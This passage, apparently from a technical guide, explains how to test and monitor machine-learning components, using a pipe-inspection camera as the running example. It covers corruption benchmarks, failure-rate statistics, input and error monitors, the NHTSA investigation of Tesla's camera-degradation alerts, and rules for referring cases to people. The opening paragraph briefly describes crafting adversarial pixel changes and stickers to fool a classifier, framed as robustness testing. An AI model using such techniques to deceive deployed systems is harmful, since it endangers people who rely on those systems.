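Crafted inputs need a separate test, because random damage seldom resembles an attack. An attacker with access to the model can calculate which pixel changes raise the score of a wrong grade fastest, and so fool the model with a much fainter change than random noise would need. Testers can run the same calculation against their own component and try physical versions of the attack, such as stickers. According to the National Academies, mathematical proofs of resistance cover only narrow classes of change and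 don't scale to large networks, so developers must still rely on tests. Passing these tests is only weak evidence that the component will resist other attacks.

### From artificial damage to real weather

The plant can easily test a component on artificial fog, but it needs to know how the component will perform in real fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real conditions using models that label every pixel of a street picture as road, car and so on. All the models were trained on the same collection of pictures. The researchers scored them on pictures from that collection with 15 kinds of artificial damage, at the middle of five severity levels, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets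 of scores, which measures how closely they rose and fell together from model to model. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was, so developers can't reliably infer from a corruption's name which real condition it represents.

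Artificial tests can match real results well on average and still rank particular models wrongly. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with questions about videos given artificial damage, such as fog or a wet lens, and about 572 real driving videos, nearly all shot at night or in rain, snow or fog. The artificial damage lowered every model's accuracy by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. Google's Gemma 4 31B beat Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in artificial rain, snow, darkness and fog, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real conditions. The two sets also used different scenes and questions, which may have contributed to the reversal. Still, a developer who used the artificial test to choose between these two models would have picked the one that did worse on the real videos.

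More realistic simulated damage may help, but a realistic appearance is not enough. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests models that count people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow to match measurements from real bad-weather photographs. The paper cautions that this checks how the images look, not whether the results carry over to real bad weather.

Similarly, training on artificial damage can improve a model's score on that damage while lowering its score on real inputs. Such training did help one of the smaller models that He and colleagues tested, raising its score on the real videos from 76.7% to 81.1%. But with more aggressive settings, longer training raised its score on artificial damage from 85.7% to 87.4% and lowered its score on real videos from 77.8% to 75.0%. A component trained on artificial glare therefore needs to be tested on real glare.

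Correlations are also limited because they compare models without measuring how well any of them performs. If every model lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation could still be perfect. Artificial damage is good for finding weaknesses and ruling out components that fail even mild versions. The plant should decide whether to accept a component based on its results on real pictures, so for the glare row somebody has to take pictures with the camera when the sun is low.

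### How many clean tests are enough

If a component passes all of n independent tests, developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A component that fails on a share p of inputs passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that a complication they have never seen may still happen.

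By this rule, 300 clean tests support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, because a component that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. A claim of under 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A claim about one kind of input has to be tested on inputs of that kind. If 2% of pipes are corroded, 300 random photographs contain about six corroded pipes. Grading all six correctly shows only that the component misses fewer than 39% of corroded pipes, by the exact formula. To claim a miss rate under 1%, the plant needs 300 photographs of corroded pipes, all graded correctly.

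The tests also have to be independent, a condition Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) state when they give the rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Ten photographs of one pipe are not ten independent tests, because a component that recognises the rust in one will probably recognise it in the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests in each group and r, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a group are. If r is 0.5, 300 photographs made up of ten each of 30 pipes count as about 55 tests and support a claim of "under 5.5%". If r is 1, they count as 30 and support only "under 10%". Tests that use the same photograph at five levels of glare need the same adjustment.

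Different kinds of damage can also duplicate one another. *CrowdCC* checks for this by comparing the models' rankings under each kind. Of 253 pairs, only one had a correlation above 0.90 and seven were between 0.80 and 0.90, so most of the kinds tested for something different.

Developers who test mostly dangerous scenes face another problem when they calculate a failure rate from the results. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate in use by weighting each scene by how often it occurs in operation. The pipe camera's overall miss rate of 9.5% was weighted this way, with unfamiliar pictures making up a tenth of the total. If they made up half the test set, the rate would be 27.5%. Developers can correct for this if they know how often each kind of scene occurs in use. Otherwise, even testing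 every scene on the list leaves the remaining risk unknown. Retraining the component also undermines the count, because the rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant.

### Inputs nobody imagined

Except for the held-out data, these tests all start from someone's idea of what could go wrong, so they can't cover an input that nobody thought of, however many are run. Developers can reduce this problem in several ways.

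In an open-ended search, a program varies many features of a scene together and keeps following the changes that make the component's output worse. It can find combinations that no engineer would have listed, such as a particular shadow on a particular bend of pipe. The program can vary only the features its designers allowed, so a search over light and angle will never test the component on a scene with a bird's nest.

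Data from a field trial can include unfamiliar inputs such as the bird's nest. Unlike targeted testing, ordinary use also reveals faults roughly in proportion to how often they occur. In their argument for statistical foundations, Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years. Neither approach is always better, and finding a rare but potentially fatal fault through a field trial is slow.

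A trial can also give a rough idea of how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. If engineers sort 10,000 photographs and find 12 kinds of oddity that each appear only once, the chance is about 0.12% per photograph, or roughly 12 new oddities in the next 10,000. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and someone has to look through the photographs to identify the oddities.

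Developers can also test the system by altering the component's output instead of its input. Whatever the pipe camera sees, the component's grade can be wrong in only a few ways. The plant can insert false C grades for pipes it knows to be corroded and check whether a patrol catches the errors, much as Nascimento's group altered what the car's control software received. This tests how the system responds to wrong grades, even those with causes nobody has imagined. It doesn't show how often those causes will arise, and the plant still needs a monitor to recognise them when they do.

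## Detecting bad inputs and wrong outputs during operation

A monitor flags failures that would otherwise go unnoticed while the component is in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, points out that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers watch for signs that tend to accompany errors. For the pipe camera, these could be rain, a picture unlike the training data, a low-confidence grade, or a thickness gauge reading that conflicts with the grade. Every such sign misses some errors and appears with some correct answers.

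### Checks on stated conditions

An ODD monitor checks whether current conditions are within the ODD's limits before the component runs. At the pipe plant, it could be a short program that rejects photographs taken after sunset or while a rain gauge detects rain. Engineers can read and verify such rules, and Dario and colleagues note that this makes certification possible.

An ODD monitor usually needs sensors other than the component's own, and it can't check a limit that no sensor measures. A rain gauge, for example, can't detect an inspector's thumbprint on the lens. The monitor also can't catch errors that occur within the limits, such as the component wrongly giving a C to rust in the shadow of a beam.

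### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data. In the simplest version, developers compute a few properties of every training picture, such as its brightness, and find the range of each property that covers nearly all the pictures. The monitor then flags any new picture that falls outside at least one range. Because the ranges exclude some training pictures, the monitor will also flag some ordinary new ones. For example, if developers cut off the most extreme 1% at each end of four properties, up to 8% of ordinary pictures will cause false alarms.

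Separate ranges also overlook odd combinations. Suppose bright training pictures are nearly always sharp, because the inspectors took them in the sun. A picture that is rather bright and rather blurred could pass both checks although no training picture looks like it. The Mahalanobis distance takes such combinations into account:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z lists the picture's properties, μ lists their averages over the training data, and the matrix Σ records how much each property varies and which ones vary together. For a picture that is 2 standard deviations brighter and 3 standard deviations less sharp than average, D is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, if the two properties are uncorrelated. If they normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8, D is about 7.9.

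Another approach uses reconstruction error. Developers train a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress each training picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from the code. The error is the average squared difference between the n original pixel values and the rebuilt ones:

R(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The network gets good at rebuilding pictures of pipes, so it distorts a picture of a bird's nest and the error R is large. This method can miss bad inputs because plain pictures are easy to rebuild whatever they show. A grey, smeared picture taken through a wet lens may have a smaller error than a sharp photograph of an ordinary pipe.

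The energy score requires no second network, because it comes from the scores that the component computes anyway. For grades with scores a, b and c, in its basic form, it is

E(x) = −log(e^a + e^b + e^c)

Unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher energy. The earlier scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 give an energy of about −2.3. Adding 5 to each score lowers the energy to about −7.3 but leaves the probabilities at 11%, 16% and 73%, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. The energy also depends on the scores' overall level.

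An alarm from the energy score is ambiguous, since the picture may be strange or the component may be processing an ordinary picture badly. For that reason, Dario and colleagues don't count the energy score as an OOD monitor, although its designers meant it as one. They group it with checks on the component's own behaviour, along with distances calculated from values inside the network.

### Checks on the component's own behaviour

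Dario and colleagues call these out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors. These monitors look for signs of an error in the values that the component produces while or after it processes an input.

The easiest warning sign to compute is the top-class probability, max(p_A, p_B, p_C). The alarm goes off when this probability falls below a limit, and choosing that limit is part of deciding which cases to refer to a person. A limit of 80% would flag the 73% grade above. The check misses wrong outputs that have a high top-class probability, as in the invented glare test.

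Developers can also train several components for the same job and measure how much they disagree. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is zero when one grade has all the probability and largest when all grades are equally likely. The disagreement among M components is

H(average of p₁ … p_M) − average of H(p₁) … H(p_M)

If two components each give A and C a probability of 50%, the result is zero, because their predictions agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives A a probability of 100% and the other gives C 100%, the result is log 2, about 0.69. The method multiplies the computation needed by the number of components. The components may also all make the same mistake, particularly if their training pictures came from one collection that had no pictures taken through a wet lens.

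Outputs over time provide further evidence. In video, a vehicle that disappears for one frame and then returns was probably there throughout. For a quantity such as wall thickness, engineers can set an alarm for any change faster than is plausible:

|yₜ − yₜ₋₁| > v × Δt

where v is the fastest believable rate of change and Δt the time between estimates. If no pipe at the plant loses more than 1 mm a year, an estimate that drops by 2 mm in a month points to an error. Steady errors pass this test, including the C that the pipe camera gives every time in strong glare.

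Slower changes show up in aggregate figures. Naveed and colleagues describe how engineers track the mix of inputs and outputs as a substitute for measuring accuracy. If the monthly share of A grades falls from 2% to 0.5%, an engineer can't tell from this which grades are wrong but has a reason to check.

### Checks against another sensor or a physical rule

Pipe walls don't get thicker, so if the estimated thickness rises from 8 mm to 9 mm and nobody has replaced the pipe, at least one of the estimates is wrong, whatever confidence the component reported. An ultrasonic gauge on a few pipes can check the estimates more directly. Engineers used rules and spare sensors like these to protect conventional systems long before they used learned components.

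These checks are harder to apply to images. Dario and colleagues observe that a camera task often has no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so there may be no simpler method to compare the output with.

The other sensor also has to fail for different reasons. Suppose the component misses 5% of corroded pipes and a second check misses 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.5% of corroded pipes get past both. If the second check fails on every pipe that the component misses, 5% get past both, the same as with no second check. A second camera next to the first is likely to have the same glare in its pictures.

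### How to judge a monitor

The share of errors caught is the fraction of wrong answers that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of right answers that it flags. In the first of the two 95%-accurate plants described earlier, the monitor flagged 45 of 50 wrong grades and 60 of 950 right ones, so it caught 90% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 6.3%.

An engineer can't judge from these two rates alone how seriously to take an alarm. At that plant, 45 of the 105 alarms were genuine, or 43%. If the developers improve the component until it makes only 5 errors per 1,000 photographs, and the monitor's two rates stay the same, the monitor will raise about 67 alarms, of which only four or five are genuine. Engineers who find nothing wrong 14 times out of 15 may stop looking carefully.

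Delay is the time from the start of a problem to the alarm, and an alarm that leaves no time to respond should count as a miss. Developers often accept a longer delay to reduce false alarms, for instance by having the monitor wait until signs of a problem have persisted. If a car's camera takes 20 pictures a second and the monitor waits for 20 suspicious ones in a row, a passing flicker won't trigger the alarm, but at motorway speed the car travels 30 metres in that second.

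A monitor should be judged mainly by how much harm remains in the whole system. For each kind of input, developers can multiply how often it occurs, how often the component gets it wrong, how often the monitor misses the error or catches it too late, and how much harm results. They then add the harm that alarms cause. A false alarm at the pipe plant wastes a few minutes, but one that makes a car brake suddenly can cause a rear-end collision. A monitor that makes the plant safer could therefore make driving more dangerous, even if its rates of missed errors and false alarms were the same in both places.

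### Recognising strange inputs and catching errors

Researchers usually rate OOD monitors by a different figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't take into account whether the component answered correctly.

At the plant that photographs 10,000 contact points a month, a monitor with a perfect AUROC for detecting unfamiliar pictures could flag all 1,000 of them but none of the ordinary pictures containing the nine missed pipes.

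Two 2023 conference papers established this criticism. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which let errors through in the same way. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued that research groups were testing their methods on different kinds of failure, although they all wanted to prevent silent failures. When they compared the methods using a common evaluation, the plain top-class probability did best overall.

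A more recent paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), questions whether many of these methods can dependably recognise strange inputs. It examines methods that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs has learned what distinguishes those two animals, and an aeroplane may have features that the network associates strongly with one of them. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

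A plant may still reasonably flag unfamiliar inputs as a precaution, even if the component would get them right, because the developers' test results don't cover such inputs and nobody knows the error rate on them. That argument doesn't apply to OMS monitors, which Dario and colleagues want developers to judge solely by whether they flag the component's errors.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

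Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a component that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. They took synthetic pictures, made with Google Earth Studio, from the existing LARD collection and discarded training pictures taken from outside the cone. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 pictures of five other runways.

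The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 more runways. The component had to draw a box around the runway, and the overlap with the true box had to be at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. A picture also counted as wrong if the component missed a runway or drew an extra box. By this strict standard, the component got 20.2% of the pictures wrong.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the cone. It could not check the weather, because the pictures came with no weather data. The OOD monitor computed each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejected any picture with an extreme value. For the OMS monitor, the researchers recorded numbers from the network's last layer whenever the network correctly detected a training runway. They sorted these records into groups and stored the range of each number within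 each group. The monitor raised an alarm when a detection's numbers did not fit the ranges of any group. Following an idea from Guérin and colleagues, the researchers left the network's mistakes out of the records so that the monitor would not accept a familiar mistake as normal.

The researchers reported each outcome as a share of all pictures. Converted into the measures above, their results are:

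| Monitors | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Pictures flagged | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 21% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 11% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 37% | 34% | 35% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 37% | 25% | 28% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 35% | 25% | 27% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% | 17.7% |

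The OOD monitor flagged 19% of pictures and caught 20% of the errors. Flagging 19% of pictures at random would catch about 19% of the errors, so on this test set the monitor was hardly better than chance. The ODD monitor did only slightly better. The OMS monitor caught as many errors as the OOD monitor with fewer than half the false alarms.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors do seem to catch mostly different errors, because together they caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% or so expected from three independent alarms with the same catch rates. But this doesn't show that they detect errors well, since alarms that are nearly unrelated to the errors can also be unrelated to one another. With all three monitors running, the system rejected 41% of the pictures, and 17.7%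 of the answers it accepted were still wrong. The OMS monitor alone gave almost the same error rate among accepted answers, 18.1%, while rejecting 11% of the pictures. The ODD monitor may still be worth having, because it keeps the component within the conditions its developers designed it for.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test pictures with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, at three levels each. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react, and they tested only the other two. Five of the 15 results show how differently these behaved:

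| Damage | Wrong answers | OOD: errors caught | OOD: false-alarm rate | OMS: errors caught | OMS: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Fog, strong | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, strong | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The OOD monitor caught every error in noisy pictures by rejecting nearly every noisy picture. Rejecting foggy pictures this way is arguably right, because the ODD excludes fog and the ODD monitor could not detect it. Dario and colleagues also consider such rejections acceptable because this kind of damage is rare. Medium frosted blur, which looks like a view through rough glass, is more worrying. It nearly doubled the errors, and both monitors flagged a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right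 ones.

Under strong noise, the OMS monitor flagged 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the component draws, so it has nothing to examine when the component misses the runway and draws no box.

Dario and colleagues judge that the three monitors reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, so other designs may do better. They also treated every picture separately, so the experiment doesn't measure delay.

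### Tesla's warning of impaired cameras

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Delay is central to the investigation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced a monitor, the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver.

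NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA estimated that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and planned to examine six more possibly related incidents.

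In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which the monitor missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the driving software used the same cameras, so the conditions that hid the other vehicle could also affect the monitor. If a count of detected errors ignores delay, it will include alerts that came too late to help the driver.

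We can't tell from nine crashes what share of impaired-vision episodes the monitor misses, because investigators start from crashes, and a timely warning that prevented one would leave no crash to report. The number of failures is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

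Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Tesla says that the driver remains responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports the company's statement that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, but that claim doesn't cover fog or dust.

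Tesla has made stronger claims in other public statements. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company dated 2 July, quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a claim that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asks whether this and similar statements are accurate. It also says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. A driver who doesn't know this depends on the alert and needs time to take over after it.

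In much of the letter, NHTSA asks for the measures engineers use to judge any monitor. It requests counts of correct, false and missed detections for two versions of the monitor, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also requests the time from an obstruction's first appearance to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD disengages. NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real problems.

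The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Making an alert less prominent makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to miss. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, while the investigation was still open, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash details, alert design and the reduction of false detections.

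## Deciding which cases to refer to a person

A monitor's warning helps only if someone acts on it, and engineers can't look at every photograph. Selective prediction uses the component's answer in cases where it is more likely to be right and refers the rest to people. The plant has to set the threshold for referring a case.

### Coverage and selective risk

Besides coverage, the plant needs to know the selective risk, which is the component's error rate on the cases it decides. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines the two as

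φ = P[s(X) = 1]

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]

Here s(X) is 1 if the component decides case X and 0 if it refers the case. The component's answer is f(X) and the true answer is Y. If all errors count equally, the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first of the two 95%-accurate plants described earlier had five errors among the 895 photographs it did not refer, so its selective risk was 0.56%.

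To see what other combinations are available, developers sort their test pictures from the most to the least confident answer and count the errors down the list. With invented figures:

| Pictures the component decides | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 most confident | 50% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 800 most confident | 80% | 8 | 1% |
| 900 most confident | 90% | 18 | 2% |
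| All 1,000 | 100% | 50 | 5% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at 5%. If all 50 errors came last in the list, the risk would stay at zero up to 95% coverage.

Researchers often compare methods by the area under this curve, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. But a plant operates at only one level, and the method with the better average may be worse there. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes two ways to pick the level. A plant with 40 hours of engineers' time a month can set the coverage and look for the lowest risk, while a plant with a safety limit can set the risk and look for the highest coverage.

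### Chow's rule

If the plant can put a price on an error, a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 gives the best place to draw the line. Let p be the chance that the component's answer is wrong, e the cost of an error and c the cost of a check. Using the answer costs p × e on average. Referring the case costs c, provided that the checker is always right. Referral is therefore cheaper when

p × e > c, or p > c/e

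If a miss costs as much as 100 checks, the plant should refer every picture with more than a 1% chance of a miss. Many papers set the cost of an error to 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) does this and states the same rule in terms of c, the cost of a check. It refers a case when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c.

The seriousness of an error depends on its direction. An engineer already checks every A, so a wrong A leads to one unnecessary check, and the 1% limit matters only for pictures graded C. The earlier picture with a 73% probability of C has a 27% chance of deserving a more severe grade. If each such mistake is counted as equivalent to 100 checks, accepting the C leads to an average loss equivalent to 27 checks, while referring it takes one check.

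Chow also showed that the limit equals the slope of the curve that relates errors to referrals. At a limit of 20%, the prediction for the next picture to be referred has a 20% chance of being wrong, so five more referrals remove about one error. At a limit of 1%, removing one error takes about 100 more referrals. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes these diminishing returns. In the table above, the 100 least confident predictions include 32 errors, and the next 100 include 10.

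Developers don't need the exact probability that an answer is wrong to decide whether to refer a case to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the limit on that probability is 20%, the decision is the same whether the probability is 12% or 4%. Developers can train a component to learn only whether each case is above or below the limit.

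The estimated probability must still fall on the correct side of the limit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule when the confidence scores are themselves estimates, as a neural network's always are. In the invented glare test, the wrong C grades in strong glare had an average probability of 88%, so a plant that trusted these figures would badly underestimate the chance of a miss. It is safer to choose the limit by counting errors on labelled pictures, separately for each important kind of input.

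### When the person makes mistakes too

Suppose the engineer who looks at a referred picture has a chance q of getting it wrong. Referral now costs c + q × e, and the rule becomes

p − q > c/e

Suppose the component's chance of error on a picture, p, is 3% and the engineer's, q, is 1%. The difference is 2 percentage points, so a plant that requires a difference of at least 1 point should refer the picture. If the picture is so dark that q rises to 2.5%, the difference is only 0.5 points, and taking a new photograph would be a better use of the time than referral. When q is larger than p, relying on the engineer's opinion makes the result worse, even if that opinion is free.

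Learning to defer trains the referral rule on the person's pattern of errors. Developers collect the person's answers to the training cases as well as the true answers, and give the component an additional possible output, "defer". During training, a wrong answer from the component counts as an error, and so does deferring a case that the person got wrong. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the component defers a case only when its own expected error is higher than the person's. If an engineer is good at spotting rust in shadows but poor at spotting it under fresh paint, the component should learn to defer the cases with shadows and answer the ones with fresh paint itself.

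Training makes many small adjustments, and a count of errors doesn't change smoothly enough to guide them, so the method minimises a smooth substitute. "Consistent" in the title means that minimising the substitute also minimises the real number of errors.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough answers from the person. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the number needed by training several models to predict where the person will be wrong, and asking the person only about cases on which the models disagree. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts with different costs, who may be people or other models. A plant could use this to send easy uncertain cases to a technician and hard ones to a corrosion specialist. With either method, the referral rule is based on the answers of particular people, so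 a change of staff can make it wrong.

### What conformal methods guarantee

With conformal prediction, the component gives a set of possible grades for each picture. The set is guaranteed to contain the true grade at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, however good the component is. The plant can accept the grade when the set holds only one and refer the other pictures to a person.

In a simple version, developers set aside 999 labelled pictures that the component hasn't trained on. For each one they compute a misfit score, 1 minus the probability that the component gave to the true grade. They sort the scores and take the 900th lowest, which might be 0.85. The set for a new picture then includes every grade with a probability of at least 15%. The picture with 11% for A, 16% for B and 73% for C gets the set {B, C} and goes to an engineer.

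*Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) sets out the ranking argument behind the guarantee. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true grade. A poor component still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger and it refers more pictures.

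Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to all sets taken together, not to the single-grade sets on which the plant acts without a check. If 10% of all sets miss the true grade, and all of those are among the 80% that contain a single grade, 12.5% of the component's own decisions are wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to each grade separately either. If 2% of pipes are corroded, the sets could leave out the true grade of every corroded pipe and still be right 98% of the time. Developers can calibrate on corroded pipes alone if they have enough photographs of them.

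When the inputs change, the new picture no longer comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, and the ranking argument fails. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured the effect on prediction tasks with data from around the COVID-19 pandemic. In validation, the share of sets containing the right answer ranged across tasks from 83.6% to 99.9%, against a target of 90%. After the shift, it ranged from 12% to 100%. Two standard tests detected a shift on every task, so they could not be used to tell which guarantees had failed. A method that keeps adjusting the limit restored the overall rate, but its sets became much less informative, which at the pipe plant would mean many more referrals.

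Developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the new conditions. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), they need to know or estimate how much more common each kind of case has become. A plant that expects twice as many wet photographs next month can double the weight of the wet ones it has, but it can't do this if it has none. For slow drift, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a weighted method that stayed near the 90% target over a period when the ordinary method fell far below it. Such a method can't adapt in time to a sudden new kind of input, which is the kind the plant most needs to refer.

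### A month of referrals at the plant

The plant that photographs 10,000 contact points a month misses 19 of its 200 corroded pipes, nine in ordinary pictures and ten in unfamiliar ones. Suppose it installs a monitor that flags 80% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of ordinary ones, whether or not the pipe is corroded. Reviewers look at all the flagged pictures and find 90% of the corrosion in them. Their verdict replaces the component's grade.

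| | Ordinary pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Referred | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Corroded pipes among those referred | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Missed by the reviewers | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Missed by the component and not referred | 8.55 | 2 | 10.55 |
| All misses | 9.45 | 3.6 | about 13 |

At two minutes each, 1,250 referrals take about 42 hours. Misses fall from 19 to about 13, of which 8.55 are in ordinary-looking pictures that the monitor did not flag.

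Misses in ordinary pictures rise slightly, from 9 to 9.45, because some of these pictures are sent to the reviewers at random, and the reviewers miss 10% of corroded pipes while the component misses only 5% in ordinary pictures. The plant could avoid this increase by letting the reviewers raise a grade but not lower it, though this would lead to more needless inspections.

Whether the referrals justify 42 hours of work depends on the cost of a miss. The 800 referrals of unfamiliar pictures prevent 6.4 misses, or one for every 125 checks. They aren't worthwhile if a miss costs only as much as 100 checks, but they clearly are if it costs as much as 1,000. A leaking pipe will usually cost far more than 100 checks, which take just over three hours.

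A rule based on confidence could find some of the misses that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose the plant also refers the 500 least confident C grades among the unflagged pictures, and tests suggest that these contain 5 of the remaining 10.55 misses. The reviewers would find 4.5 of them. Misses would fall to about 8.5 a month for another 17 hours of work, or 111 checks per miss prevented. Checking 500 unflagged C grades at random would find less than one miss. The gain depends on the component being less confident when it is wrong, which the plant has to measure on its own pictures. Neither rule would catch confident mistakes in ordinary-looking pictures.

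### Breast screening in Sweden

Two large studies of breast screening show how referral works with real cases. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to reading with the program Transpara.

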